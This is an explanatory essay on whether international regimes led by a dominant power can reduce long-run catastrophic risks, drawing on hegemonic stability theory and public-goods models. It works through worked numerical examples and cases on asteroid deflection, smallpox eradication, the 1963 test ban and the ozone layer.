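# Whether regimes led by dominant powers can govern long-run catastrophic risk

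## What a regime, a dominant power and a long-run catastrophic risk are

States govern many of their common affairs through international regimes, which are sets of shared rules and procedures for one matter, such as trade, radio frequencies or the spread of nuclear weapons. Many of these regimes began with one or two powerful states, which often also paid for them and enforced them. Some of the dangers that states try to govern this way could kill very many people, though perhaps not for decades.

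Suppose that one country has most of the world's expertise in a dangerous technology, along with the inspectors, money and diplomatic weight to bring other countries under common safety rules. Its companies also earn more from the technology than anyone else's, and its armed forces rely on it. This country could do the most to control the danger, but it would also give up the most by doing so. Can rules made under its leadership reduce the danger over decades, or will its profits and its rivalry with other states weaken them? Artificial intelligence has some of these features. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe account for most AI development, while the long-term consequences will be global.

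### What counts as a regime

Political scientists mostly start from Krasner's definition in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982). A regime is a set of explicit or tacit "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures" on which states' expectations converge in one area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of conduct, expressed as rights and obligations. Rules require or forbid specific acts, and decision-making procedures are members' usual ways of making and carrying out collective choices. For nuclear weapons, one principle is the belief that more nuclear-armed states would make nuclear war more likely. A norm obliges states without the weapons not to acquire them. A rule requires those states to open their nuclear material to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and voting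 by the agency's governing board is one of the procedures.

Krasner gave principles and norms more weight than rules and procedures. A regime survives a change in its rules if members keep its norms, but if they abandon the norms, they have either a new regime or none. A regime weakens when its parts become inconsistent with each other or when practice departs from them. In his example, spies who work under diplomatic cover weaken the regime that protects diplomats, but their secrecy suggests that the norm still stands. When groups with the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats, they challenged the norm itself. People can disagree about which kind of change is happening. Rich countries described special trade terms for poor countries as a temporary exception to equal treatment, while speakers for the poor countries saw them as the start of a different order based on redistribution.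 A powerful state that exempts itself from a rule may likewise call the exemption temporary, and outsiders may not believe it.

A regime is usually wider than any one treaty. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger 1996), a review of research on regimes, points out that the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons come from several sources besides the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. These include the export guidelines that nuclear suppliers agreed in London, the IAEA's statute, and the Tlatelolco and Rarotonga treaties, which keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America and the South Pacific. A treaty that settles a single bargain and creates no continuing expectations is not a regime.

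Unlike a regime, which is a set of rules, an organisation can act. The IAEA can hire inspectors and publish reports. An organisation can also work in many areas at once, as the United Nations does. An alliance is a promise among some states to help one another against an outside opponent, whereas opponents can belong to the same regime. By the mid-1980s, for example, the Eastern and Western blocs in Europe shared a regime on peacetime troop movements, although years of talks had produced no agreement on how many troops each side could keep.

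Some fields have several overlapping sets of rules and no central institution. Tallberg and colleagues call this a regime complex and apply the term to the AI rules of the early 2020s. According to Council of Europe figures they cite, national authorities launched 154 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, and international organisations launched 166.

Scholars also disagree about how to tell whether a regime exists at all. Some count a regime only where states mostly follow the rules. Robert Keohane, a leading theorist of regimes, objected that this is circular if one then uses the regime to explain the behaviour. Others look at whether governments reproach, excuse or justify a breach. According to Hasenclever and colleagues, Keohane proposed looking for explicit rules that governments have agreed to and still cite as valid, even if they do not always obey them. His proposal suits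 an inquiry into whether regimes reduce danger, because counting only obeyed rules would exclude the failures and make regimes look more effective than they are. However, it also excludes purely tacit regimes.

### Dominant powers and the regimes they lead

A dominant power, or hegemon, is a state with enough of the relevant resources to set rules and make others follow them. It may dominate the world at large, with the biggest economy and the strongest armed forces, or it may dominate one field. When Western countries restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc after the Second World War, the embargo's success at first depended almost entirely on American export policy. Overall strength does not always give a state power in a particular field. The technologically advanced countries could not simply ignore poorer ones in allocating radio frequencies and satellite slots, because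 the International Telecommunication Union gave every member one vote.

A single dominant power can announce terms and wait for others to accept them, but two powers of similar strength have to bargain over any rules that bind them both, though each may lead its own allies. The United States and the Soviet Union bargained in this way over arrangements meant to avoid an accidental war. Scholars dispute whether the United States is still the only dominant power or now shares that rank with China, and the answer may differ by field.

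Three signs show that a regime is hegemon-led: a dominant power started it, largely pays for or enforces it, and has more say than others over its decisions. The technology embargo clearly shows the first two. The United States sponsored it and secured its partners' cooperation by linking export controls to Marshall Plan aid, the American money for rebuilding Western Europe. For the third, Krasner cites the monetary institutions from the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, whose rules reflected American preferences much more than British ones.

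Such influence may not show up in a count of votes. Krasner's later work, as summarised by Hasenclever and colleagues, lists ways a strong state can shape an outcome before anyone votes. It can decide who takes part. It can set the order in which states act, since a state that moves first and won't change its position leaves the others to adapt. It can also use threats and promises to change what the others stand to gain or lose. Leadership is a matter of degree, because a state can show some signs of it and not others, as when it pays most of a body's bills but has only one vote among many. Many regimes show none of these signs. Studies of Arctic issues and of East–West relations found several that formed without any dominant power.

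### Long-run catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on a global scale, up to human extinction. It is long-run when much of that harm would occur after today's leaders have left office. Two different kinds of danger fit this description.

One kind of long-run catastrophic risk is already present each year. Nuclear war is the standard example, since it could happen this year or in any later year. If the yearly chance of such an event is *p* and stays constant, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of 1 per cent, the chance is about 4 per cent over a leader's four-year term and about 63 per cent over a century. Even a danger that exists today is therefore mostly a long-run danger, because nearly all of the accumulated chance lies beyond any one government's time in office. Some of the risk still falls within a leader's own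 term, however, and restraint this year reduces this year's risk.

The other kind of danger builds slowly. Greenhouse gases are an example, because much of the harm depends on the stock in the atmosphere rather than on a single year's emissions. A government that cuts emissions bears the expense now, while most of the benefit arrives decades later. If it does nothing, it may see little difference before it leaves office, and its successors cannot undo the build-up just by stopping emissions. Leaders' time horizons, meaning how far ahead they look, therefore matter more for this kind of danger. Some technologies may combine the two kinds, with a chance of catastrophe each year that rises as the technology grows more powerful.

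### Three tests for a hegemon-led regime

Compliance is not enough to show that a regime lowers the hazard. Hasenclever and colleagues divide a regime's effectiveness into whether members keep the rules and whether the regime achieves its purpose, and members can fully comply with weak rules while the danger grows. The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence. If the yearly chance of catastrophe without a regime is 1 per cent, the chance of fifty years without disaster is about 60 per cent. A regime that halved the yearly chance would raise that to about 78 per cent, so fifty years without disaster hardly distinguishes a useful regime from a useless one. Better evidence comes from earlier in the causal chain, such as the number of states with a weapon, the tonnes of a gas released, or the record of accidents and near misses.

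One test of a regime is whether it limits the leader as well as the followers. A leader can keep a rule for decades because it never wanted to do what the rule forbids, so its compliance is evidence of a limit only when it stood to gain from breaking the rule. The political scientist Mark Zacher made a similar point about states in general, arguing that a rule's force is doubtful if states tend to break it on the few occasions when they would gain by doing so. A regime that fails this test may still lower the risk if the danger comes mainly from what other states do.

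*Does it last when the leader's interest changes?* Much of the theory concerns a leader that loses power, and its predictions conflict. In Krasner's account, a regime that rests on the leader's pressure should collapse as the leader weakens, whereas Arthur Stein expected free-riding countries to start contributing once the leader stopped. But a leader can also keep its power and lose interest, for example after an election, a technical breakthrough or the rise of a rival. It can then weaken the regime from within as well as leave it. Over a century, some change of this kind is close to certain. Krasner's distinction between rules and norms helps in judging whether the regime has lasted. New rules may be a sensible adaptation, but if the leader abandons the norm, or if practice moves steadily away from the rules, the regime has failed the test even if the treaty is still in force.

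### Power, interests and ideas

Realists explain regimes by power. There is no world government to protect states, so each must look after its own survival, and the rules reflect what the strongest want and can get. Susan Strange, who thought the concept of a regime misleading, argued that such arrangements are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or the perception of national interest shifts. Krasner later took the milder view that states often agree that some common rule would be better than none but disagree about which rule, and that power decides. One branch of realism, hegemonic stability theory, ties the strength of a regime to the presence of a dominant state. Realists would expect a regime to last about as long as the balance of power and interest behind it.

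Institutionalists, whom Hasenclever and colleagues call neoliberals, explain regimes by shared interests. Their usual model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two parties does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. A regime helps because monitoring exposes cheats, and because a state that cheats loses reputation and may find other governments unwilling to deal with it on other issues. Rules are also hard to negotiate, so members tend to keep imperfect ones after the original conditions have passed. Some problems are instead what Lisa Martin called suasion games, in which the only stable outcome satisfies one party and leaves the other aggrieved. The aggrieved party must offer rewards or make threats to get any cooperation. Michael Zürn expected regimes to be least likely in such cases. A leader that profits from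 a dangerous activity, and fears the danger less than others do, could well be the satisfied party.

Constructivists, called cognitivists in the same review, explain regimes by ideas. They argue that governments have to interpret their situation before they know what their interests are, and that knowledge can change the interpretation. In Krasner's example of quarantine, political concerns mostly decided national health rules until scientists found the microbe that causes cholera and showed that mosquitoes carry yellow fever. After that, accepted science decided them. He adds that knowledge has little effect unless policy makers widely share it, a condition that is hard to meet for a catastrophe nobody has yet seen. A more radical group holds that institutions also shape how states understand themselves. To judge whether a norm has survived a breach, scholars of this school look at what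 follows, because a government that offers excuses for breaking a rule still accepts that the rule applies to it.

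## When a dominant power pays to protect everyone

Hegemonic stability theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump lasted so long because no country took charge of the world economy after 1929. He concluded that the world economy needs a single country to keep it stable. He was writing about trade and money, but similar reasoning could apply to protection against any danger that threatens many countries.

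### Why order might need a hegemon

Kindleberger treated economic stability as a global public good, a benefit that reaches all countries whether or not they paid for it. If banks are failing in several countries, an emergency loan that stops the panic in one of them also helps the others. In *Hegemonic stability theory*, Webb and Krasner (1989) set out why small and medium-sized countries do better to free-ride, which means enjoying the good while others pay for it. These countries know that their own contributions will barely change the chance that the good is provided. If the world has only such countries, they provide too little of it. A very large country gains so much from stability that it benefits even if it pays the full cost, so on this account order depends on having one.

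In Kindleberger's account, the stabiliser keeps its market open to goods that other countries cannot sell elsewhere and keeps lending abroad when the world economy slows. It also acts as lender of last resort, lending in a panic when nobody else will.

Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, attributed a different motive to the leader. He assumed that states want income, growth, social stability and political power, and asked how open trade affects each. Trade disrupts a large, advanced economy less than others because trade is a smaller share of its output and its skilled workers can change industries more easily. Trade also gives the large state power. Its partners would suffer more than it would if trade stopped, so it can win concessions by threatening to close its market. It therefore wants open trade for its own benefit, and draws other countries in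 by offering access to its market or threatening ruinous competition. The political scientist Robert Gilpin gave a similar account.

Webb and Krasner stress how much these two versions differ. In Kindleberger's, all countries want the good and only lack a way to organise its supply. Gilpin and Krasner did not assume a common interest, because a country that gains less than its rival may end up less secure even if it is richer. In their view, the leader builds the order that suits it, and any benefit to other countries is a by-product. If they are right, a dominant power would protect others from a catastrophe only as far as doing so served its own power.

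### When one state will pay alone

Kindleberger's version rests on a simple comparison. Let *B* be the total benefit of the good to all countries, *C* its cost, and *s* one state's share of the benefit. That state gains by paying the entire cost if

*s* × *B* > *C*.

A hypothetical network of laboratories that detects new epidemics early would be worth 100 to the world and cost 20. A state that receives 25 per cent of the benefit could pay the full cost and still be 5 better off, while other countries would receive 75 without paying. A state with a 15 per cent share would gain only 15, so it would not pay 20. If no other state has a larger share and states do not cooperate, the network never opens and the world forgoes a net benefit of 80.

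The threshold in this example is a 20 per cent share of the benefit, but it rises with the cost. If the network cost 5, any state with more than a 5 per cent share would pay for it, and nobody would need a hegemon. If it cost 60, even a state with a 50 per cent share would refuse. A country can therefore be dominant enough to supply one kind of protection but not another.

Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, applied a similar condition to any government that organises cooperation. The government's costs must be lower than the "net discounted value" of the benefits it expects to capture. Discounting makes a benefit count for less the later it arrives, so a government that discounts heavily may refuse to pay for protection even when its share of the benefits is large.

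### The interwar evidence

Britain had done much of the stabilising work before 1914. Kindleberger argues that by 1929 it was too weak to continue, and that the United States was strong enough but unwilling to take over. Much of the detail comes from Krasner's history of the period. American loans helped Germany pay reparations to Britain and France, which used them to repay their war debts to the United States. American lending shrank in the late 1920s, which put all of these payments at risk. Congress then raised tariffs in 1930, prompting other countries to adopt protectionist measures. Britain could not act as lender of last resort, and in September 1931 it left the gold standard, under which countries fixed their currencies to gold. In 1933 President Roosevelt took the United States off gold just before a London conference meant to rebuild the monetary system.

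Scholars dispute what this history proves. Krasner considers it debatable whether the United States was large enough to lead, because its share of world trade was only 26 per cent greater than the next country's and its share of world investment 55 per cent greater. In the late nineteenth century, Britain's shares had been about twice those of any rival.

If the United States was large enough to gain by leading, its failure to lead needs another explanation. Krasner traced it to domestic politics. American tariffs had protected home industries for a century, and congressional committees tended to settle disputes among those industries by raising protection for all of them. Britain, by contrast, kept its markets open and its banks focused on foreign business long after its lead had shrunk, because earlier policy had strengthened the financiers who gained from openness. Krasner's theory fitted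 trade from 1820 to 1900 and from 1945 to 1960, but it did not fully explain 1900 to 1913, the interwar years or the period after 1960. The paying-alone condition can show what would benefit a state as a whole, but it does not guarantee that the state's government will act on it.

A rival explanation is that the rules themselves were at fault. In *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, Eichengreen (1987) accepted that dominant powers had sometimes helped, but found much of the monetary evidence hard to reconcile with the theory. He later argued in *Golden Fetters* that the gold standard carried the initial shock from the United States to other countries, magnified it, and kept policymakers from stopping bank failures and containing the panic. If so, a strong leader that made everyone stay on gold could have deepened the slump, because leadership stabilises whatever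 rules the leader supports, including harmful ones.

An essay in RIETI's *Perspectives from Around the World* points to the lack of a public authority for Europe, which suffered many of the Depression's worst effects. A common institution might have done part of what Kindleberger wanted a hegemon to do. Kindleberger was less categorical in later work. Governments handled debts, tariffs and exchange rates better after 1945 than after 1918, and Kindleberger (1988), in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, allowed that the improvement might be due to better economic knowledge or to American leadership. Two periods of leadership and one gap between them are too few cases to separate these causes.

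### Snidal's objections

In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) criticized the theory's logic as well as the evidence for it. The theory has to assume that the good is public and that states cannot act collectively to supply it. Snidal thought that the first assumption often fails, which limits the cases the theory covers, and that the second probably fails even in those cases.

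Suppose two states have 15 and 18 per cent of the benefit from the laboratory network. Neither would pay the full cost of 20 alone. Together they gain 33, so they could pay 9 and 11 and each come out ahead. Each also has a reason to keep its promise, because if it stops paying, the other will too. The followers of a 25 per cent hegemon have no such reason, because they know the hegemon will pay anyway. A small group can therefore do the hegemon's job, provided its members can agree on how to divide the cost.

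Snidal went further and argued that a hegemon's decline can leave the world better off and spread the burden more fairly. To extend the example, suppose that more laboratories would add 50 to the world's benefit and 15 to the cost. The 25 per cent hegemon would gain only 12.5 from them, so it builds just the basic network. If none of its followers has more than 5 per cent, joining with any one of them would not justify the extra expense. Years later the hegemon has slipped to 18 per cent and a second state has risen to 15. Together they would gain 16.5 from the extra laboratories, so it is worth their while to build both parts. The world's net benefit rises from 80 to 115, and the old leader no longer pays for everything. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, found Snidal's defence of his conclusion faulty but supported the conclusion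 with a different model. Eichengreen's history also gives it some support, since negotiation and joint action were central to the monetary system even while one country dominated it.

Open trade may not be a public good, because a country can lower its tariffs for some partners and keep them high for others. Britain and France signed a trade treaty in 1860, and similar treaties soon linked almost all of Europe, while the United States kept its tariffs and took little part. When countries can exclude those that don't contribute, free-riding is less of a problem and a generous leader is less necessary. Access to a safety technology or a shared vaccine stock could be limited to contributors in the same way, but the benefit of a lower chance of a global epidemic could not.

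A powerful leader may also make others pay. Snidal separates a benevolent strand of the theory, in which the leader provides the good, from a coercive one. In the laboratory example, the leader could demand 60 of the 75 that the other countries gain. They would still be 15 better off than without the network, and the leader's net gain would rise from 5 to 65. If it demanded more than 75, it would need force to keep them in the network. Krasner's cases include both force and pressure. Britain made India join its trading system, and the United States used its economic hold over Britain to end British trade preferences within the empire.

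An exploitative leader might still reduce a danger, since the laboratories would detect epidemics no matter who funded them. But the regime would be less durable, because countries that get little out of it have less reason to maintain it once the leader can no longer compel them.

Eichengreen's work suggests that even a strong leader may be bad at enforcement. He modelled two countries that share a monetary system. Either can devalue its currency to take output from the other, but each devaluation disrupts the system and harms both countries in proportion to their size. Suppose a devaluation gains a country 3 units of output and causes disruption worth 10. A country that makes up a fifth of the system bears only 2 of the disruption, so it devalues. Its large partner could win back the 3 by devaluing in turn, but would bear 8 of the new disruption, so it does nothing. Two countries of equal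 size would each bear 5, so neither would devalue first. The large country keeps the rules but does not deter the small one from breaking them, and the system is most stable when its members are similar in size.

The model covers only retaliation in kind. A leader can also punish through trade, aid or diplomacy, as the United States did when it tied Marshall Plan money to its technology embargo. If the technology is hazardous, the leader would have to use such means, because answering another country's reckless project with one of its own would add to the danger.

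### Regimes without a hegemon

Keohane's work on regimes helps explain how Snidal's small group might find the bargain it needs. He argued that the theory of hegemonic stability covers only who can supply a regime, not why governments want one. He developed his account of that demand in the 1982 article and in the book *After Hegemony* (1984).

The two states with 15 and 18 per cent gain 33 from a network that costs 20, which leaves 13 to share. If negotiating the deal and checking on each other cost 15, they would not make the deal. If they faced a series of similar problems, a standing framework with agreed procedures might cut that cost to 5 per deal and leave 8 to share each time. A framework that cost 20 to set up would then pay for itself by the third deal. Keohane expected demand for regimes to grow as issues become more numerous and more closely connected, because separate deals then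 interfere with one another.

Governments also want information from a regime. They hesitate to sign agreements when a partner may know more than they do, or may promise what it cannot deliver. A regime exposes cheats and brings working-level officials into regular contact, which shows each government what its partners are likely to do. Keohane inferred that secretive governments would find it harder to cooperate than open ones. He also expected cooperation to become riskier as an issue gained prominence in domestic politics, because a partner's behaviour would then be harder to predict.

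Keohane used a model of cartels from the economist Oliver Williamson to explain why regimes might outlast the power that built them. In the model, cooperation and communication reinforce each other, and cooperation settles at either a high or a low level. Reaching the high level takes much better conditions than staying there, so a leader may have to start a regime that others can later maintain without the leader. For the same reason, once a regime has collapsed, the conditions that used to sustain it may not be enough to bring it back.

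Keohane did not claim that institutions could replace a hegemon entirely. Regimes have no means of coercion, so any enforcement has to come from their members. He also wrote that nobody knew how far information and habit could make up for lost power.

Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner predicted in the 1970s that American decline would make the world economy less open and less stable. Webb and Krasner found that world trade nevertheless grew faster than output, by 6.0 against 4.3 per cent a year in the 1970s and 2.9 against 2.1 per cent from 1980 to 1987. Exchange rates and oil prices became less stable, but the system did not collapse. However, American decline had largely stopped. The United States produced about 40 per cent of the output of the industrial democracies in both 1970 and 1986, so the continued openness could reflect either the durability of regimes or the continued presence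 of a hegemon. Defenders of the theory could also argue that order breaks down some time after power is lost, but Webb and Krasner observed that nobody had systematically analysed how long such delays last.

A leader may also stop paying while it is still strong. *Prepare For The Global Euro*, a commentary in BasisPoint Insight, describes a new "Kindleberger gap", in which the United States refuses to supply global public goods and no clear successor exists. Keohane's argument about persistence applies less well here, because the withdrawing state still has the resources to obstruct the others.

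### From economic crises to catastrophes

In trade and banking, governments can use past crises to estimate what stability is worth. For an unprecedented catastrophe, *B* is the size of the loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability, and both may be guesses. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world 100,000, and a safety programme that costs 20 a year lowers the yearly chance of it by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected benefit is 100 a year, so a state with a 25 per cent share gains 25 and is willing to pay for the programme. If another expert estimates that the programme lowers the chance by only half as much, and the state accepts that figure, its share is worth 12.5 and it refuses.

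A larger potential loss can also give more states a reason to pay for protection alone. If the same programme guarded against a loss of 1,000,000, any state with more than 2 per cent of the benefit would gain by paying for it alone. By this logic, protection against the worst dangers should be the easiest to fund and should not require a hegemon. When governments leave such protection unfunded, they may doubt the probabilities or give little weight to the future. They may also be waiting for one another, since each state willing to pay would prefer that another pay first.

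Kindleberger's stabiliser mostly manages crises. A lender of last resort steps in after a panic has begun, and whether it has worked is clear within months. Krasner found that governments tended to change course only after external shocks, such as the famine that led Britain to abolish its tariffs on grain in 1846, or the six years of world war that preceded American leadership. A smaller accident might give governments the same kind of warning about a dangerous technology, but if the first serious failure is also the catastrophe, they will learn too late to prevent it.

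The information that sustains regimes in Keohane's account may also be scarcer when a regime exists to prevent rare disasters. Members value a regime more as they see it work, but this kind has few chances to show that it works. It would have to earn their support through inspection reports, shared research or the handling of near misses.

Keohane's article distinguishes regimes that control what states do from regimes that insure their members against losses, as when oil importers agree to share supplies in an emergency. He expected insurance regimes to spread as American power declined, because they demand less of their members. But insurance makes little sense if a catastrophe would strike all members at once and with equal severity, since none could help the others. The political scientist Robert Jervis suggested to him that rivals might still want a scheme that kept a disaster from changing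 their relative strength. Keohane doubted that the states which came through in better shape would honour it. For a danger that spares nobody, states are left with control regimes, which require a coalition that has effective power in the field and enough incentive to use it.

The paying-alone condition also assumes that the leader only has to contribute money. A rich state can pay for laboratories and inspectors while its own companies and armed forces carry on as before. But if those companies and forces are a source of the danger, the leader would have to give up some of their activities, and its wealth does not make that easier.

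## Which risks one power can reduce and which require its own restraint

A dominant power's money is enough to address some risks, but it achieves little against others unless weaker countries also act or the dominant power stops some activity of its own.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, drew part of this distinction. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good equals the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer pointed out that it may instead equal the smallest contribution or the largest. If *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *xₙ* are the efforts of *n* states, their protection *X* may follow any of these rules:

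- sum of efforts: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *xₙ*
- weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *xₙ*)
- best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *xₙ*)

Suppose three states make efforts of 2, 5 and 30. Their protection is 37 under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 30 under the best-shot rule. If the strongest state doubles its effort to 60, protection rises to 67 under the sum rule and 60 under the best-shot rule, but stays at 2 under the weakest-link rule.

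Scott Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, applied these rules to relations between states and added mutual restraint, which he defines as "agreeing what states ought not to do". Under mutual restraint, protection depends on what states refrain from doing, so a rich state cannot supply it simply by spending more.

The rules also affect how much people free-ride. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and their experimental results matched. Someone who holds back under the weakest-link rule lowers their own protection as well as everyone else's, while under the best-shot rule a second large effort is wasted. Real dangers often fall between Hirshleifer's two rules, which Cornes (2007) treats as the extremes of a range.

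### One best effort: asteroids

One successful mission to deflect an asteroid would protect every country in the asteroid's path, and a second would add nothing. A dominant power that meets the paying-alone condition can therefore supply this protection by itself, giving up only money.

NASA, the American space agency, has already tested a way to change an asteroid's orbit. On 26 September 2022 its DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one and was no threat to Earth. Dimorphos had taken just under 12 hours to complete an orbit, and the collision shortened that by about half an hour. NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success. The mission cost roughly $325 million.

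This method works only if someone finds the asteroid years before impact. NASA is building a $1.2 billion space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to search for such objects. According to The Space Review, it is due to launch by June 2028 and should help NASA find at least 90 per cent of nearby objects 140 metres or more across, a goal that Congress set two decades ago. If the United States would suffer a quarter of the world's losses from an impact, which is roughly its share of world output, the telescope is worth its full cost to the United States once the expected benefit to the world exceeds $4.8 billion.

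The weak point is the leader's willingness to keep paying. For the 2026 budget year the White House requested $3.9 billion for NASA's science programmes, and Congress provided $7.25 billion. Both versions funded the telescope well, with $266.3 million in the request and $300 million in the final budget, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. For 2027 the White House again proposed cutting NASA science, this time by 47 per cent, according to Space.com's *Deja vu*. A House committee instead backed at least $283.7 million for the telescope, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The White House also wanted to cancel OSIRIS-APEX, a probe on its way to the asteroid Apophis, but the committee's May 2026 bill protected it, according to The Planetary Society's *House Appropriators advance key NASA funding bill* (2026).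 The full House and the Senate had yet to act.

Congress has so far kept the work going, perhaps partly because of a recent asteroid scare. A Live Science article, *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder*, describes a hearing held after astronomers briefly gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a notable chance of hitting Earth. But when one country supplies the protection, all the others depend on its yearly budget.

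Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a state able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. If deflection became routine, states would need an agreement on restraint as well as a working spacecraft.

### The weakest participant: smallpox

A country that vaccinates all its own people against smallpox is still at risk while the virus circulates elsewhere. To eradicate the disease, a dominant power has to get the countries doing least to do more. Suppose that eradication would cost a poor country 10 and benefit it by only 4. The poor country won't pay for the campaign on its own, but a rich country that gains 50 from eradication could cover the missing 6. Doing this for eight such countries would cost the rich country 48, but a ninth would raise the total to 54, more than eradication is worth to it. If the campaign fails in even one country, the disease will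 not be eradicated, despite the money spent on the others.

Governments were slow to take on smallpox eradication. The first head of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed it in 1953, but several countries thought it technically impossible. The WHO instead began a campaign against malaria, which failed despite spending of more than $2 billion, according to Disease Control Priorities. The Soviet Union revived the smallpox proposal in 1958, when the disease was endemic in about 59 countries with some 60 per cent of the world's people, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*. The early plan relied on donated vaccine and left national governments to find most of the money and staff. Progress was slow, as one would expect when the result depends on the countries with the least to spend.

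A larger campaign against smallpox began in 1967 and cost about $23 million a year until 1979, according to the Center for Global Development. Foreign donors gave $98 million, with the United States giving the most, and the countries that had the disease paid about $200 million. The historian Erez Manela writes that the United States provided much of the funding and the Soviet Union most of the vaccine. By 1973 five countries still had smallpox, and health workers there concentrated on finding and containing outbreaks. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

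The two dominant powers paid for only part of the campaign, but that part supplied what poorer countries lacked. Working through the WHO helped. *Smallpox Eradication*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also credits the relative independence of the health experts and eradication's fit with each superpower's interests. The Cold War kept the two apart at first, but their competition for influence later gave them a reason to take part.

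Money and leadership do not guarantee this kind of success. CSIS counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, of which only the one against smallpox had succeeded. The weakest participant may also have more urgent problems. *Towards the endgame and beyond*, a review of disease elimination, points out that famine was a far greater danger in Ethiopia than the mild form of smallpox circulating there. According to the same review, the last stage can be the hardest because people see less reason to get vaccinated as cases become rare, even though the campaign still needs them to.

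Eradicating smallpox did not require either superpower to give up anything important, but destroying its own samples of the virus would have. The United States and Russia still keep laboratory stocks, and the World Health Assembly has repeatedly put off setting a date to destroy them, partly because each country worries about the other's biological weapons.

### Restraint between rivals: the test ban

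Suppose that each of two rival states gains *g* from a dangerous activity, and that each one's activity does harm *d* to both of them. If *g* is greater than *d* but less than 2*d*, each will go ahead even though both would be better off if neither did. For example, if *g* is 6 and *d* is 4, each ends up with −2 when both go ahead and with 0 when both hold back. A state that holds back alone ends up with −4, while its rival gets 2.

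This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, and Barrett (1999) notes that restraint fails if the players meet only once and nobody can enforce an agreement. A dominant power can stop its own activity, but it will be worse off than before if its rival continues. It could in principle pay the rival to stop, but few governments would take money to fall behind in military technology.

Nuclear testing had much of this structure. Tests in the open air helped each side improve its weapons, but they spread radioactive fallout around the world. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain informally stopped testing in 1958, and the halt lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. Talks on a complete ban failed mainly over how to detect underground explosions. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered two or three.

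On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. In the example, suppose underground testing kept 5 of the 6 units of military gain and produced almost no fallout. A state that returned to open-air testing would then gain 1 unit but suffer 4 units of harm from its own fallout, so neither side would have much reason to break the rule.

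The treaty reduced fallout. The three signatories stopped testing in the open air, and radioactive carbon in the atmosphere soon began to decline. But it did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and American underground testing continued until 1992. The American military chiefs had made their support conditional on a vigorous underground programme and readiness to resume open-air tests, and President Kennedy agreed. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate that the treaty would help to prolong America's technological lead.

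The treaty did limit the leaders, since some open-air experiments had military value that underground tests could not match, but it demanded more of countries with less experience. France and China had only begun to develop their weapons and refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Rules that place little burden on the leaders may look to other countries like a way of keeping them behind, and critics make the same complaint about nuclear non-proliferation.

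These cases suggest that leadership by a dominant power works best when the power must spend money and worst when it must give something up. A richer state can more easily afford a telescope or a vaccination campaign, but the further ahead a state is in a dangerous field, the more it loses by stopping. The ozone layer looks like an exception, because the leader did agree to give up a valuable product.

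### The sum of efforts: the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The gases last for decades and mix around the globe, so the damage depends on the world's total emissions.

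A dominant power acting alone mostly just delays a danger like ozone depletion. By 1987 the United States accounted for 27 per cent of world CFC use, according to *Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a file of White House papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. If it had stopped completely while use elsewhere grew by 3 per cent a year, world use would have returned to its old level in about eleven years.

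The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the choices in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988). The treaty, the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, required a 50 per cent cut in CFC use by 1998 and froze the use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, gives the agency's projections of ozone loss alongside its costs and benefits. The dollar figures cover only the United States and are in billions of 1985 dollars.

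| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |

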